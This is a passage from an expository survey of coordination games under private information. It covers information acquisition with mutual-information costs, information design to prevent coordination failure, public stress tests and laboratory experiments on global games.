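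According to a chapter by Veiel and Olivier Gossner in Veiel's *Essays on Information Economics* (2025), a player in either model has essentially the same beliefs about how the other's signal compares with her own, whatever her own signal is. Doubt can therefore pass from each signal to the next without weakening. In the electronic mail game, a report of the other player's count breaks this pattern.

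Bergemann and colleagues identify several cases in which closeness reduces to ordinary closeness of probabilities, including independent beliefs, perfectly correlated beliefs, and structures that all share the same finite set of possible beliefs. Higher-order beliefs can cause a discontinuity only if there are at least two players, at least two states and no limit on the number of different beliefs players may hold.

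They also prove that every information structure is close to a finite one in which a player's belief about the state identifies all her higher-order beliefs. A model could therefore use a tiny change in a player's belief about the state to represent what a secondary signal adds. This means a single signal per player can convey nearly everything that separate primary and secondary signals can, as long as its errors don't have to follow the regular pattern of a global game.

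## Choosing whether to learn about the payoffs or about other players

So far, the players have not been able to choose what they know. In practice, a depositor can study the bank's accounts, ask what other depositors have heard, or do neither. Her best choice depends on what she expects the others to learn, so gathering information can itself become a coordination game.

### Why coordination makes information more valuable

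Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, study this problem in a very large population where each player picks a number, such as a price, instead of a safe or risky action. Each player wants her number to be close to the target

(1 − r)s + rā,

where s is the payoff state, ā is the average number picked, and r is a weight below 1. Her loss is the squared distance from the target. If r is positive, she wants to match the others, and if it is negative, she wants to differ from them. When the players' information is fixed, the game has only one equilibrium, so any multiplicity must come from the choice of information.

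Suppose s has mean 0 and variance 1, and a fraction k of the players pay to learn it exactly. Uninformed players pick 0. Informed players pick some number a, so the average is ka, and a must equal (1 − r)s + rka. Solving for a gives

a = s(1 − r)/(1 − rk).

An uninformed player misses the target by this amount, so learning s is worth ((1 − r)/(1 − rk))² to her on average.

| Share of players who learn s | Value of learning it, r = 1/2 | r = 0 | r = −1 |
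|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Half | 0.44 | 1 | 1.78 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The better informed the others are, the more closely the average follows the state. If r is positive, the two parts of the target then move in the same direction, so the target varies more and a player who doesn't know the state loses more. If r is negative, the two parts partly cancel, and that player loses less. Hellwig and Veldkamp prove that this pattern holds for any mixture of private and shared signals. Players who want to do what others do therefore want to know what others know, even when they can learn only about the state and the errors in their signals are independent.

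With r = 1/2 and a cost of 0.5, everyone learning s is an equilibrium, and so is nobody learning it. Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, show that both equilibria exist whenever the cost is between (1 − r)² times the variance of s and the variance itself. With r = −1 and a cost of 2, there is only one equilibrium, in which about 41 percent of the players learn s.

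### Newspapers and research departments

This multiplicity arises because players must learn everything or nothing. Suppose instead that they can buy any amount of precision for 0.04 per unit, and that r is 1/2. Each player does her own research, so errors are independent. If everyone has precision t, a little more precision is worth 1/(2 + t)² per unit to each player. That value equals the cost only when t is 3, so there is one equilibrium. Players still value information more when others have more of it, but this effect is too weak to create a second equilibrium.

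Now suppose the players all get the same newspaper and choose how many pages to read. A page that the others have read helps a player predict both the state and the average action, because the others' actions reflect any errors on that page. If everyone has read enough to reach precision t, the last page is worth 1/(1 + t)² per unit of precision. A page that nobody else has read helps her predict only the state, which has a weight of 1 − r in her target, so it is worth (1 − r)² times as much, or a quarter as much when r = 1/2. Everyone stopping at the same page is an equilibrium if the cost per unit of precision lies between these two values.

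Hellwig and Veldkamp's formula also covers signals whose errors are partly shared:

| Correlation between players' errors | Equilibrium precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 to 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 4 |

There can also be several equilibria that differ in which pages people read. If everyone reads the business section, the average action reflects that section's errors, so nobody wants to switch to the foreign news.

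In a global game, a little private noise is enough to make the equilibrium unique. It doesn't have this effect here, because the value of a page depends on variances and covariances, which are common knowledge, not on the signals players receive.

Hellwig and Veldkamp apply the idea to firms that pay to update their knowledge of demand. Firms that want their prices to be similar may all update on the same date. The average price then stays constant until that date and then jumps, although economists had introduced costly updating to explain why prices adjust gradually.

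Players also learn from shared sources in Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2012), but the model has only one linear equilibrium. Players decide how carefully to read each source. A source's accuracy depends on its own error, and its clarity determines how much attention a player needs to avoid misreading it.

Hellwig and colleagues attribute the different result to how players add information. In the newspaper model, the value of reading more drops suddenly once a player has read everything the others have read. In Myatt and Wallace's model, a player who pays slightly more attention than the others only reduces her own misreading of the same source a little further, so the value of attention doesn't drop suddenly. For example, if a source's own error has variance 1, r is 1/2, and each unit of precision in reading it costs 0.04, the only equilibrium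 precision is 1.5.

In this equilibrium, players look at the clearest sources even if those sources are inaccurate. When a player has hardly looked at a source, misreading it causes by far the most error, so the source's accuracy barely affects what she gains from a first look.

### Mutual information as the cost of attention

Hellwig and colleagues note that Myatt and Wallace's model can again have several equilibria if the cost of attention depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities a and 1 − a is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). It is 1 bit if the answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain.

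The mutual information between a signal and its subject is how much the signal reduces entropy about the subject on average. If a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound, a report that is right 60 percent of the time provides 0.03 bits, one that is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits, and a perfect one provides 1 bit. Christopher Sims popularised the use of mutual information in economics to measure how much attention a signal requires, in models of what he called rational inattention.

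Suppose a player chooses between a safe and a risky action and pays λ times the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. She has no reason to pay for details that don't affect her action, so her best signal amounts to a recommendation to play safe or take the risk. If the risky action is better than the safe one by an amount g, and she takes the risky action with overall probability p, her odds of taking it are

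p/(1 − p) × e^(g/λ).

This is the logit rule that Matějka and McKay derived for a single decision-maker. When λ is 0.05 and p is 1/2, a gain of 0.3 makes her about 400 times as likely to take the risky action as the safe one. She never eliminates mistakes, because the marginal cost of reducing her doubt rises without limit as the doubt approaches zero. She makes mistakes that greatly reduce her payoff much less often than those that reduce it slightly.

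Mutual information also does not depend on how similar two states are. Distinguishing a state of 0.299 from one of 0.301 requires no more mutual information than distinguishing 0 from 0.6, if the probabilities are the same.

### Learning anything about the state

*Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations* (Yang, 2012) applies this kind of cost to a coordination game. Players can learn anything they like about the payoff state, but nothing directly about each other's signals. When the cost is low, efficient coordination is possible, but there are many equilibria.

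In Carlsson and van Damme's game from earlier, the risky action pays θ if the other player also takes it and θ − 1 otherwise. With ordinary private noise, the only equilibrium has a cutoff at 1/2. But suppose Bob takes the risky action almost exactly when θ is above 0.3. Ann's gain from taking it too then jumps from −0.7 to 0.3 at that point, so she wants to learn whether θ is above 0.3 and has little use for other information. Bob wants to learn the same thing if Ann's action also switches at 0.3.

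Let m be the probability that each player takes the risky action at a particular θ. By the logit rule,

ln(m/(1 − m)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (θ − 1 + m)/λ.

The left side has a slope of at least 4 in m, and the right side has a slope of 1/λ. If λ is below 1/4, the equation can therefore have both a high and a low solution at the same θ, and the players can switch between them at many different values of θ. With λ = 0.05 and θ equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, a cutoff of 0.3 is an equilibrium. Each player takes the risky action about 99.8 percent of the time just above the cutoff and almost never just below it.

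The players might instead focus on a cutoff of 0.9 and waste most of their opportunities. As λ falls to zero, any cutoff from 0 to 1 becomes possible. Yang also finds that being able to throw information away may make players strictly better off, although it can't help someone who decides alone.

Multiple equilibria depend on the sharp jump at the cutoff. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* assumes that players can't perfectly distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together, and finds that a unique equilibrium returns as the cost of information becomes small. Suppose the probability that Bob joins rises smoothly from 0 to 1 within a narrow range around a cutoff t. Over that range, Ann faces every probability between 0 and 1, and her average gain from the risky action is t − 1/2. She would therefore raise her own cutoff slightly if t is below 1/2 and lower it if t is above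 1/2, so the only equilibrium cutoff is 1/2. With a sharp jump, Ann never faces the probabilities in between, and moving her cutoff in either direction makes her worse off.

### Learning about each other's signals

In Yang's model, players can't respond to each other's mistakes. When θ is 0.4 and Bob misjudges it, the return on Ann's risky action falls from 0.4 to −0.6, but she can't find out. *Games with Unrestricted Information Acquisition* (Denti, 2015) lets each player's signal depend on the other's signal as well as on the state. Ann's payoff now falls by λ times the mutual information between her signal and the pair consisting of the state and Bob's signal.

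For θ between 0 and 1, whether the risky action is better for Ann depends entirely on what Bob does. As information becomes easier to acquire, she therefore gives more of her attention to his signal and less to the state. She takes more care to avoid the mismatch that would lose her more. If θ is 0.6, she loses 0.6 by playing safe when Bob takes the risk, and 0.4 by taking the risk when he plays safe.

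We can find how often each outcome occurs by applying the logit rule twice. Suppose the distribution of θ is symmetric around 1/2, includes states below 0 and above 1, and each player takes the risky action half the time overall. When Ann plays safe, Bob's odds of taking the risky action are e^((θ − 1)/λ). When Bob takes the risky action, Ann's odds of taking it are e^(θ/λ). Multiplying them gives the odds of joint risky play against joint safe play:

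e^((2θ − 1)/λ).

If θ is above 1/2, these odds grow without limit as λ falls, and if it is below 1/2, they fall to zero. For θ = 0.6:

| Cost of information, λ | Both risky | Both safe | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.001% |

Mismatches disappear much faster than joint mistakes, because players learn more about each other than about the state. In the limit, they learn whether the risky action is risk dominant, but not the exact value of θ.

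Denti proves this more generally for potential games, in which a player who changes her action gains as much as a single function, the potential, rises. In the example, the potential is 0 if both play safe, θ − 1 if one takes the risk, and 2θ − 1 if both do. As the cost of information vanishes, players choose the combination of actions with the highest potential, provided that each action in that combination is dominant in some state. In an investment game with finitely many identical players, every player then takes the risk-dominant action.

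### Large populations

Denti finds that there are again several equilibria if there are infinitely many players. If the players' errors are independent, the errors average out, and the share of players taking the risky action depends only on the state. A player who knows the state then gains nothing from learning about anyone else's signal, so Yang's equilibria are still equilibria even though players could learn about each other. In the version of the example with infinitely many players, any cutoff from 0 to 1 is possible as information becomes easy to acquire.

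Learning about others becomes less valuable as the number of players grows. In the equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.3, each player mistakenly plays safe about 0.2 percent of the time just above the cutoff. If Bob is the only other player, his mistake changes Ann's gain from 0.3 to −0.7. If there are a hundred others, about 30 would have to make the mistake at once before she wanted to change her action.

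But multiple exact equilibria appear abruptly, only when the population is infinite. With n players and the same symmetric assumptions, the odds of everyone taking the risky action against everyone playing safe are e^(n(θ − 1/2)/λ). For θ = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, these odds are about 7 to 1 with two players and 22,000 to 1 with ten. Risk dominance therefore determines the outcome more strongly as a finite group grows. In a large finite group, Yang's other cutoffs are best seen as approximate equilibria, in which players could gain a tiny amount by paying attention to one another.

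Denti finds that when actions are complements, players coordinate on learning about one another's information in some equilibria, even if the population is infinite.

### What the published article keeps

*Unrestricted information acquisition* (Denti, 2023) keeps the 2015 draft's joint logit rule and its selection of the highest potential as information costs go to zero. It covers only finitely many players, so the result for infinitely many players depends on the 2015 draft.

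The article also gives a weaker result for a broader class of information costs in symmetric games with two players and two actions. As these costs become small, the probability that both players take an action is at least as high in states where that action is risk dominant as it is on average, and it does not fall as the action becomes less risky. But players may take the other action with some probability. In the special case of mutual information, they are certain to take the risk-dominant action. Denti also reports Hoshino's finding that some specially constructed costs can support any selection of equilibria, although economists have no independent reason to use those costs.

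Some games have no equilibrium. Suppose Ann wants to match the state and Bob wants to match Ann. When the cost of information is low, Bob's signal should follow Ann's, including her mistakes. Ann's signal is then correlated with Bob's even conditional on the state. This correlation is useless to her, but because mutual information is symmetric, she bears a cost for it as well as Bob. She would change her signal to avoid the cost, and he would change his to follow her again. In many situations, it would be more natural for only Bob to bear the cost.

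### Why reports create equilibria and chosen signals remove them

Secondary signals have the opposite effect in Grafenhofer and Kuhle's version of the electronic mail game, where accurate reports of the other player's count create several equilibria.

One reason is that Yang's players don't face the chain of caution that the reports break. Even without learning about each other, they have many equilibria, because they can focus on the same event and be almost sure that the other has noticed it too.

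A report of Bob's count is wrong with the same probability however much the mistake lowers Ann's payoff. Once the reports are accurate enough, she and Bob can safely follow any of several rules. Denti's players, by contrast, choose which mistakes to avoid, and each player's mistakes depend on the others' signals.

To see the effect, suppose that θ is 0.4 and the players adjust their actions in turn, as in a model from evolutionary game theory that leads to a similar formula. When both are taking the risky action, a player who plays safe by mistake loses 0.4. When both are playing safe, a player who takes the risk by mistake loses 0.6, so this mistake is less common. Because each player follows the other's signal closely, one player's mistake can lead the other to switch too, and the pair moves from joint risky play to joint safe play more easily than back. As information becomes easier to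 acquire, they spend nearly all their time playing safe.

A game's only equilibrium can be a poor one. In Ann and Bob's original game, with a critical belief of 2/3, the odds of joint risky play in the good state are proportional to e^(−1/λ), so they almost always play safe when information is easy to acquire (small λ). They almost never mismatch, but they miss the gain from taking the risky action together, which they could have had with fixed reports.

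### Deciding whether to look again

These players choose their information before seeing anything. Depositors more often hear something first and then decide whether to investigate. Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, study this sequence in the attack model, where c is again the cost of attacking and θ the regime's strength. Before any signals arrive, every value of θ is equally likely. Each player then gets a free private signal of θ and can buy a second one at a cost of C.

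Players with very good or very bad news decide at once, while those in between buy the second signal. Whatever the second signal's cost and accuracy, an attack succeeds exactly when θ is below 1 − c, just as it would if nobody could buy more information.

The reason is clearest from a comparison with a population in which everyone gets both signals for free. At the critical state, a share 1 − c of that population would attack. When the second signal costs 0.02, Liao and Szkup's proof implies that exactly 2 percent of players at that state stay out but would have attacked after seeing it. Another 2 percent attack but would have stayed out after seeing it. The two groups are the same size because optimists and pessimists both forgo the second signal once the expected benefit of avoiding a mistake falls to 0.02. Their effects on the size of the attack therefore cancel out.

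Better information still helps individual players choose correctly when θ is away from the critical state. The result also holds if players can buy many signals, or signals about how many others have already attacked, which are also just evidence about the state.

The result is exact only if all states are equally likely beforehand. If players start with an informative common belief, more of them may switch in one direction than in the other. If that belief is vague compared with their private signals, the result is still approximately true.

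A planner who wants as many attacks as possible to succeed could do much better by controlling who gets the second signal. She would offer it only to pessimists, who would otherwise stay out but may attack if the news is good. Optimists already intend to attack, and bad news could dissuade them. In equilibrium, more optimists and fewer pessimists buy information than under this policy.

For example, suppose c is 1/2 and the two signals are equally accurate. Without the planner, attacks succeed at strengths below 0.5. Under the planner's policy, half the players attack after their first signal at the new critical state, and a quarter of the rest attack after their second. The total is 62.5 percent, so attacks succeed at strengths below 0.625. As the number of available signals grows, the planner can keep offering them to players who are still unconvinced until almost everyone attacks. The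 critical strength then approaches 1, and coordination failure nearly disappears. This calculation ignores the cost of the signals.

The planner can carry out this policy only if she knows who is pessimistic, which depends on signals that only the players see. Subsidies don't solve the problem, because paying part of the cost for everyone encourages both optimists and pessimists to look again, and the two effects cancel as before. Liao and Szkup prove that the critical state doesn't change even if she reimburses only the buyers who end up attacking, or only those who don't.

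## Designing private information to prevent coordination failure

Liao and Szkup's planner can choose who gets a second signal, but not what it contains. A bank regulator or the organiser of a joint project may have more control and be able to decide which facts to publish, which to tell only some players and which to withhold. Economists call this information design. The designer here wants players to take the risky action but can't order them to.

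### Making a good outcome possible or certain

Most work on information design assumes that players will play the designer's preferred equilibrium. The designer then only needs to send each player a private recommendation that she is willing to follow if the others follow theirs, a condition called obedience. Obedience makes the good outcome an equilibrium, but everyone playing safe may also be one.

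A cautious designer judges an information structure by its worst equilibrium. With strategic complements, this is the equilibrium in which agents take the risky action least often, so if everyone always takes it even in that equilibrium, no other equilibrium exists. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that, in games of incomplete information, a designer can safely limit herself to obedient recommendations if and only if she assumes that her preferred equilibrium will be played. A designer who plans for the worst equilibrium may need other kinds of messages.

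### Telling only one player

Moriya and Yamashita (2020), in *Asymmetric-information allocation to avoid coordination failure*, study a manager who wants two workers to make an effort. In one of their examples, the state is equally likely to be excellent or merely good, and each player gains the following from the risky action:

| State | Other player risky | Other player safe |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 1 |
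| Good | 1 | −2 |
| Average of the two | 2 | −0.5 |

In the good state, the payoffs are the same as in Ann and Bob's original game. In the excellent state, the risky action is worth taking whatever the other player does.

If the designer tells the players nothing, each faces the average payoffs. Neither wants to take the risky action alone, so both playing safe is an equilibrium. If she tells both players the state, they take the risky action when the state is excellent, but both playing safe is an equilibrium when it is good.

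Now suppose she tells only Bob, and Ann knows this. When Bob learns that the state is excellent, he takes the risky action whatever Ann does. Ann doesn't know the state, but she knows that Bob will join her at least when it is excellent. The risky action therefore earns her at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½ on average, so she takes it. Bob can work this out, so he takes the risky action in the good state too, for a gain of 1.

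| Who learns the state | Worst equilibrium | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | always safe | 0 |
| Both | risky only in the excellent state | 1.5 |
| Only Bob | always risky | 2 |

The best equilibrium is worth 2 in all three cases, so telling only Bob helps solely by removing worse equilibria. A contagion argument rules these out, with willingness to start spreading instead of caution. Ann has to remain uninformed, because if she knew the state was only good, she could no longer count on Bob to start.

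The manager in Moriya and Yamashita's model can also pay a bonus to each worker if the project succeeds. Suppose that effort costs a worker 3. In the excellent state, one worker's effort raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and a second worker's adds another 60. In the good state, the figures are 10 and 40. A bonus of 10 then produces the payoffs above. To make effort by both workers the only equilibrium, the bonus has to be just above the following amounts:

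| Who learns the state | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Neither | 12 |
| Only one | 8.57 |
| Best possible private messages | 8 |

A manager who trusted the workers to play the best equilibrium would tell them nothing and pay a bonus of only 6. With a bonus of 8, a worker who exerts effort breaks even on average if the partner is equally likely to work or not, so risk dominance again determines the limit.

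Telling one worker can be worse than telling neither, because the informed worker must be willing to work even after bad news. If the second worker's effort added only 20 points in the good state, Bob would need a bonus of 15 to work in that state. The manager would do better to tell neither worker and pay 12.

### An imaginary order of moves

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, determine what private information can achieve in the worst equilibrium of any two-action game with strategic complements and finitely many players and states. Their main condition is sequential obedience.

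Suppose the designer asks players one at a time to take the risky action, in an order that may be random and may depend on the state. A player knows how the designer chooses the order, but not the state or her own place in the order. Sequential obedience requires that she strictly gain, on average, from agreeing whenever asked, even if only the players asked before her take the risky action. The order is only used to test an outcome, and in the actual game everyone acts at once.

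In the example, suppose the designer asks Bob first in the excellent state and Ann first in the good state. Ann then takes the risky action with Bob in the excellent state and alone in the good one, so she gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½. Bob takes it alone in the excellent state and with Ann in the good one, so he gains ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Both gains are positive, so the outcome in which both always take the risky action passes the test.

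Morris and colleagues prove that every outcome of a worst equilibrium satisfies both obedience and sequential obedience. Sequential obedience is necessary because players reach the worst equilibrium if they all start by playing safe and then switch, one at a time, whenever their information makes switching strictly worthwhile. Each switch brings a positive expected gain, so the average gain is also positive, and the order of the switches therefore satisfies the condition.

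Conversely, the two conditions are sufficient if, in some state, the risky action is best whatever others do and everyone sometimes takes it. The proof builds a chain of private messages that starts from this state.

### What private messages add

The designer may also want players to take the risky action in some bad states. In the main example of Morris and colleagues, the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and Bob has a higher cost of investing than Ann:

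| | Ann invests alone | Ann invests with Bob | Bob invests alone | Bob invests with Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Bad state | −7 | −4 | −8 | −5 |

The designer wants as many players as possible to invest. How well she can do depends on the equilibrium she expects and on whether her messages are private:

| Designer's situation | Average number who invest |
|---|---|
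| Players choose her preferred equilibrium | 1.9 |
| Worst equilibrium, private messages | 1.5 |
| Worst equilibrium, public messages only | 1.29 |

With a public message, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, so one of them must be willing to invest alone. Ann is willing to do so if the probability of the bad state is at most 2/9. The designer can therefore send an encouraging message in all good states and two-sevenths of bad states.

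With private messages, the designer can encourage Ann and Bob to invest in almost half of the bad states. If she instead encouraged them publicly in exactly half, Ann would expect to gain 2 by investing with Bob and lose 1 by investing alone, while Bob would expect to gain 1 by investing with Ann and lose 2 by investing alone. It would then be an equilibrium for both to invest, but also for neither to invest.

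To remove the second equilibrium, the designer gives each player a private number, much like a count in the electronic mail game. She draws a starting number at random from a very wide range, then draws an order in which Ann comes first with probability two-thirds. The player who comes first gets the starting number plus one, and the other gets the starting number plus two. When the state is good, she occasionally gives both players a 1 instead. A player who sees a 1 therefore thinks the state is probably good and invests regardless of what the other does.

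At higher numbers, Ann thinks there is about a 1/3 chance that Bob's number is lower than hers. If we have already shown that he invests at lower numbers, her expected payoff from investing is at least 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. Bob thinks there is about a 2/3 chance that Ann's number is lower, so his expected payoff is at least 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. If the designer encourages them in slightly fewer than half of bad states, both expected payoffs become positive, and repeating the argument for each higher number shows that they invest at every number.

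She can't go beyond half, because not investing would then be risk dominant on average. By Kajii and Morris's robustness result, a small chance that some players are sure to invest couldn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody invests.

In the worst-case optimum, Ann and Bob either both invest or both stay out, even though their costs differ. A designer who trusted them to play the equilibrium it prefers would have Ann always invest and Bob invest 90 percent of the time. Morris and colleagues prove that perfect coordination is optimal in potential games if the players aren't too different and the designer doesn't value partial participation too highly. Each player who joins makes it easier to persuade the rest, so the designer gains by encouraging all of them in the same states.

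### When a public test is enough

Regulators usually publish the results of bank stress tests. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study such announcements when investors already have private signals and the regulator expects them to play the worst equilibrium. The bank survives if the share of investors who fund it exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the bank's strength. Funding the bank is the risky action, and it yields 1 − c if the bank survives and −c if it fails.

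Suppose that c is 0.6, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, and each investor's signal has an error uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. Without a test, the bank fails at strengths up to 0.6, as in an ordinary global game. If the regulator passes every bank stronger than a threshold just above 0.52, investors fund all of them. If investors instead expected passing banks to fail below 0.58, the marginal investor would still expect to gain from funding the bank, because the pass rules out the strengths below 0.52 that she would otherwise have considered possible. Failure below 0.58 therefore isn't an equilibrium.

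The results are very different if investors have no information of their own:

| Investors' own information | Regulator's messages | Strengths between 0 and 1 at which the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private signals | none | up to 0.60 |
| Private signals | public threshold test | up to 0.52 |
| None | public threshold test | up to 0.67 |
| None | private messages | almost none |

When investors have no signals, a pass leaves them all with the same beliefs. One of them must then be willing to fund the bank alone, which requires a 60 percent chance that θ is above 1. When investors have their own signals, the more optimistic ones can go first and the others follow. Private messages can create such differences among investors who have none. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that simple global-game signals are enough to do this in a large population of identical players.

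Inostroza and Pavan prove that the regulator is never worse off if she also announces whether the bank would survive the worst equilibrium under her original policy. If it would, the announcement rules out only states in which funding the bank loses money, so investors become more willing to fund it. Everyone then takes the same action, some because they are confident in the bank and others because they rely on the confident investors. The regulator has to preserve this difference in reasons, so she shouldn't reveal the bank's exact strength.

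A pass-or-fail announcement is enough if announcements can't change which investors are more optimistic. They can't when higher signals always favour higher strengths, as with normal or uniform errors. Otherwise, further public details can help. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, investors who hear only that a bank has passed think there is a 1/2 chance that it would survive without their support, which is too low for them to fund it. If the regulator also announces whether the bank's strength is intermediate or extreme, one group becomes confident enough to fund it alone and the other group follows, with the order depending on which of the two is announced.

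The best public test may pass some weaker banks while failing stronger ones. In the numerical example, the regulator could pass banks in a narrow band of strengths a little below 0.52 if it failed those in an even narrower band just above 0.52. The marginal investor at a strength of 0.6 has a signal of 0.62, which already rules out strengths below 0.52, so passing some of those banks doesn't worry her. Inostroza and Pavan find that a single threshold is optimal if investors' signals are noisy enough and the regulator gains sufficiently more from saving a stronger bank than from saving a weaker one.

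### Commitment, secrecy and long chains of reasoning

These results assume that the designer commits to a policy before she learns the state. In the investment example, whenever the state turned out to be bad, she would want to encourage Ann and Bob to invest. But if they expected this, Bob would lose 0.5 on average by investing, even if Ann always invested too, so he would stay out.

A designer who releases information over time can need less commitment power. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) study a designer who stays silent while players take her preferred action and releases inconclusive public information if they start to switch away from it. They show that this policy leaves only one equilibrium, the one in which players take her preferred action the most, and that she never wants to abandon the policy. She doesn't need private messages, but she must be able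 to respond as play unfolds.

The designer also needs players to keep their messages private. Morris and colleagues show that if she fears players might share messages in the way that is worst for her, she can do no better than with a public signal. In the investment example, the average number of investors then falls from 1.5 to 1.29.

Even one player's ability to share information can bring back the bad equilibrium. Suppose that Bob, the only player who learns the state in the first example, can prove to Ann that the state is excellent when it is. If she expects him to do so whenever he can, she concludes from his silence that the state is only good, and she plays safe. Bob then plays safe in the good state too. In the excellent state he wants to show her the proof, because her joining raises his payoff from 1 to 3. An unproven claim would be less harmful, because Bob would also want to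 make it in the good state if Ann believed him.

The amount of reasoning players must do depends on the design. Telling only Bob requires three short steps, but the chain of numbers can require far more. With one version of Morris and colleagues' construction, Ann and Bob invest 74 percent of the time, close to the limit of 75 percent, but their numbers average about 100. A player who sees 100 has to follow a hundred steps to rule out staying safe. Morris and colleagues note that *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, uses a much smaller set of messages in a symmetric two-player case, but nobody has yet found the smallest number needed in general.

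### Sharing information without a designer

When no one controls the signals, players may have to pool what they know themselves. Players choosing how much to invest may exaggerate good news to encourage one another, as players on a network may. Veiel proposes a market in worthless tokens to make this exaggeration costly.

Suppose a project's quality is a whole number. Ann's evidence always leaves two neighbouring values possible, while Bob's always leaves two values that differ by two, so exactly one value fits both. For example, Ann may know the quality is 3 or 4, while Bob knows it is 1 or 3. They need to find out that it is 3.

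The qualities 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the primes 2, 3, 5 and 11. Each player multiplies the primes for the qualities she considers possible, which gives 5 × 11 = 55 for Ann and 2 × 5 = 10 for Bob. Each player then submits a demand for tokens that increases with the logarithm of this product. Veiel chooses the demands so that the market price is proportional to the sum of the logarithms, here ln 55 + ln 10 = ln 550. Both players can recover 550 = 2 × 5² × 11 from the price. The prime 5 appears twice, so they learn that both consider a quality of 3 possible.

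If the scale of payments is 1, Ann pays Bob about 1.70 for tokens. Suppose Bob exaggerates by trading as if the quality were 2 or 4. The product becomes 55 × 33 = 3 × 5 × 11², which misleads Ann into believing that the quality is 4. But Bob now receives only 0.51 for his tokens, so he loses 1.19 by lying. The lie isn't worthwhile if he values the extra investment at less than that.

The same payments reward players for understating what they know. If Ann trades as if the quality were 2 or 3, she saves 1.30, and here the price still reveals the right answer. But she doesn't know Bob's evidence, and there is a one in four chance that the two reports will have no value in common, after which everyone invests nothing. Veiel analyses exaggeration in detail but says only that a symmetric argument rules out understatement. Larger payments deter exaggeration but make understatement more attractive,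 and it isn't clear that there is always a size that deters both.

The price also has to be precise. In this example it is about 6.31, and rounding it to 6.3 would give a product of about 545, which leads to the wrong primes. Even if the market works perfectly, it reveals only the quality. Veiel assumes that once the players know the quality, nobody investing is always an equilibrium, so they can share everything they know and still fail to coordinate.

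## Experiments with private signals in coordination games

Theory often can't predict which equilibrium players will choose when a game has several. Even when it predicts a single equilibrium, the prediction may depend on more reasoning than people actually do. Experimenters can study both problems because they set the payoffs and signals themselves and know what each equilibrium requires of players.

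### Attacks by groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the attack model on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They published the results in 2004 as *The Theory of Global Games on Test*.

Subjects played in groups of 15. The safe action paid either 20 or 50 points, and the risky action paid Y points if enough members of the group took it and nothing otherwise. The state Y was equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer participants the risky action needed to pay off. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each subject saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions.

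About 92 percent of the inexperienced subjects' strategies were consistent with a sensible threshold. The table compares their average thresholds with the prediction for private signals. A lower threshold means more risk-taking.

| Safe payoff | Players needed when Y = 50 | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
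| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

The prediction was accurate when the safe action paid 20, but subjects took more risks than predicted when it paid 50. Subjects took more risks when they all knew Y, although they rarely reached the efficient threshold, which equals the safe payoff.

Thresholds varied about as little across groups in which everyone knew Y as across groups with private signals, even though the theory allows many thresholds when everyone knows Y. In the most common version with a safe payoff of 20, the standard deviation across groups was 4.5 points with public information and 4.0 with private. So although public information made attacks slightly more likely, it did not make them harder to predict.

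Heinemann and colleagues found that one simple belief explains most of the behaviour under public information. If a subject thinks that each of the others will independently take the risky action with probability 2/3, her best thresholds in the four cases are 23.5, 40, 50 and 52. She can choose these thresholds without reasoning about what the others believe. However, the researchers chose 2/3 after seeing the data, and any probability from 0.60 to 0.68 fits equally well.

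### A chain of four steps

The contagion argument in a global game can have any number of steps. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) reduced it to four steps in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*. They ran 11 sessions with 16 subjects each, who played 50 rounds in pairs with changing partners.

In their main game, the risky action pays 80 if both players take it and 0 otherwise. The safe action pays X, which is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. Each player gets one of five private signals about X. The only equilibrium is to play safe at every signal, as the following averages show:

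| Signal | Possible values of X | Average safe payoff | Most that the risky action can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 80, 90 | 86 | 80 |
| U | 70, 80, 90 | 81.4 | 80 |
| W | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 53.3 |
| Y | 50, 60, 70 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| Z | 50, 60 | 54 | 34.7 |

At T and U, the safe action is better even if the other player is certain to take the risk. At W, a player has to realise that someone with a T or U will play safe. The argument then continues to Y and finally to Z.

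Over all 50 rounds, subjects took the risky action 5 percent of the time at T and 33 percent at Z. They quickly learned to avoid it at T and U, but needed about 30 rounds to do so at the other signals. By the end, they took it only 12 percent of the time at Z. When both players knew that X was 50, they took it 62 percent of the time.

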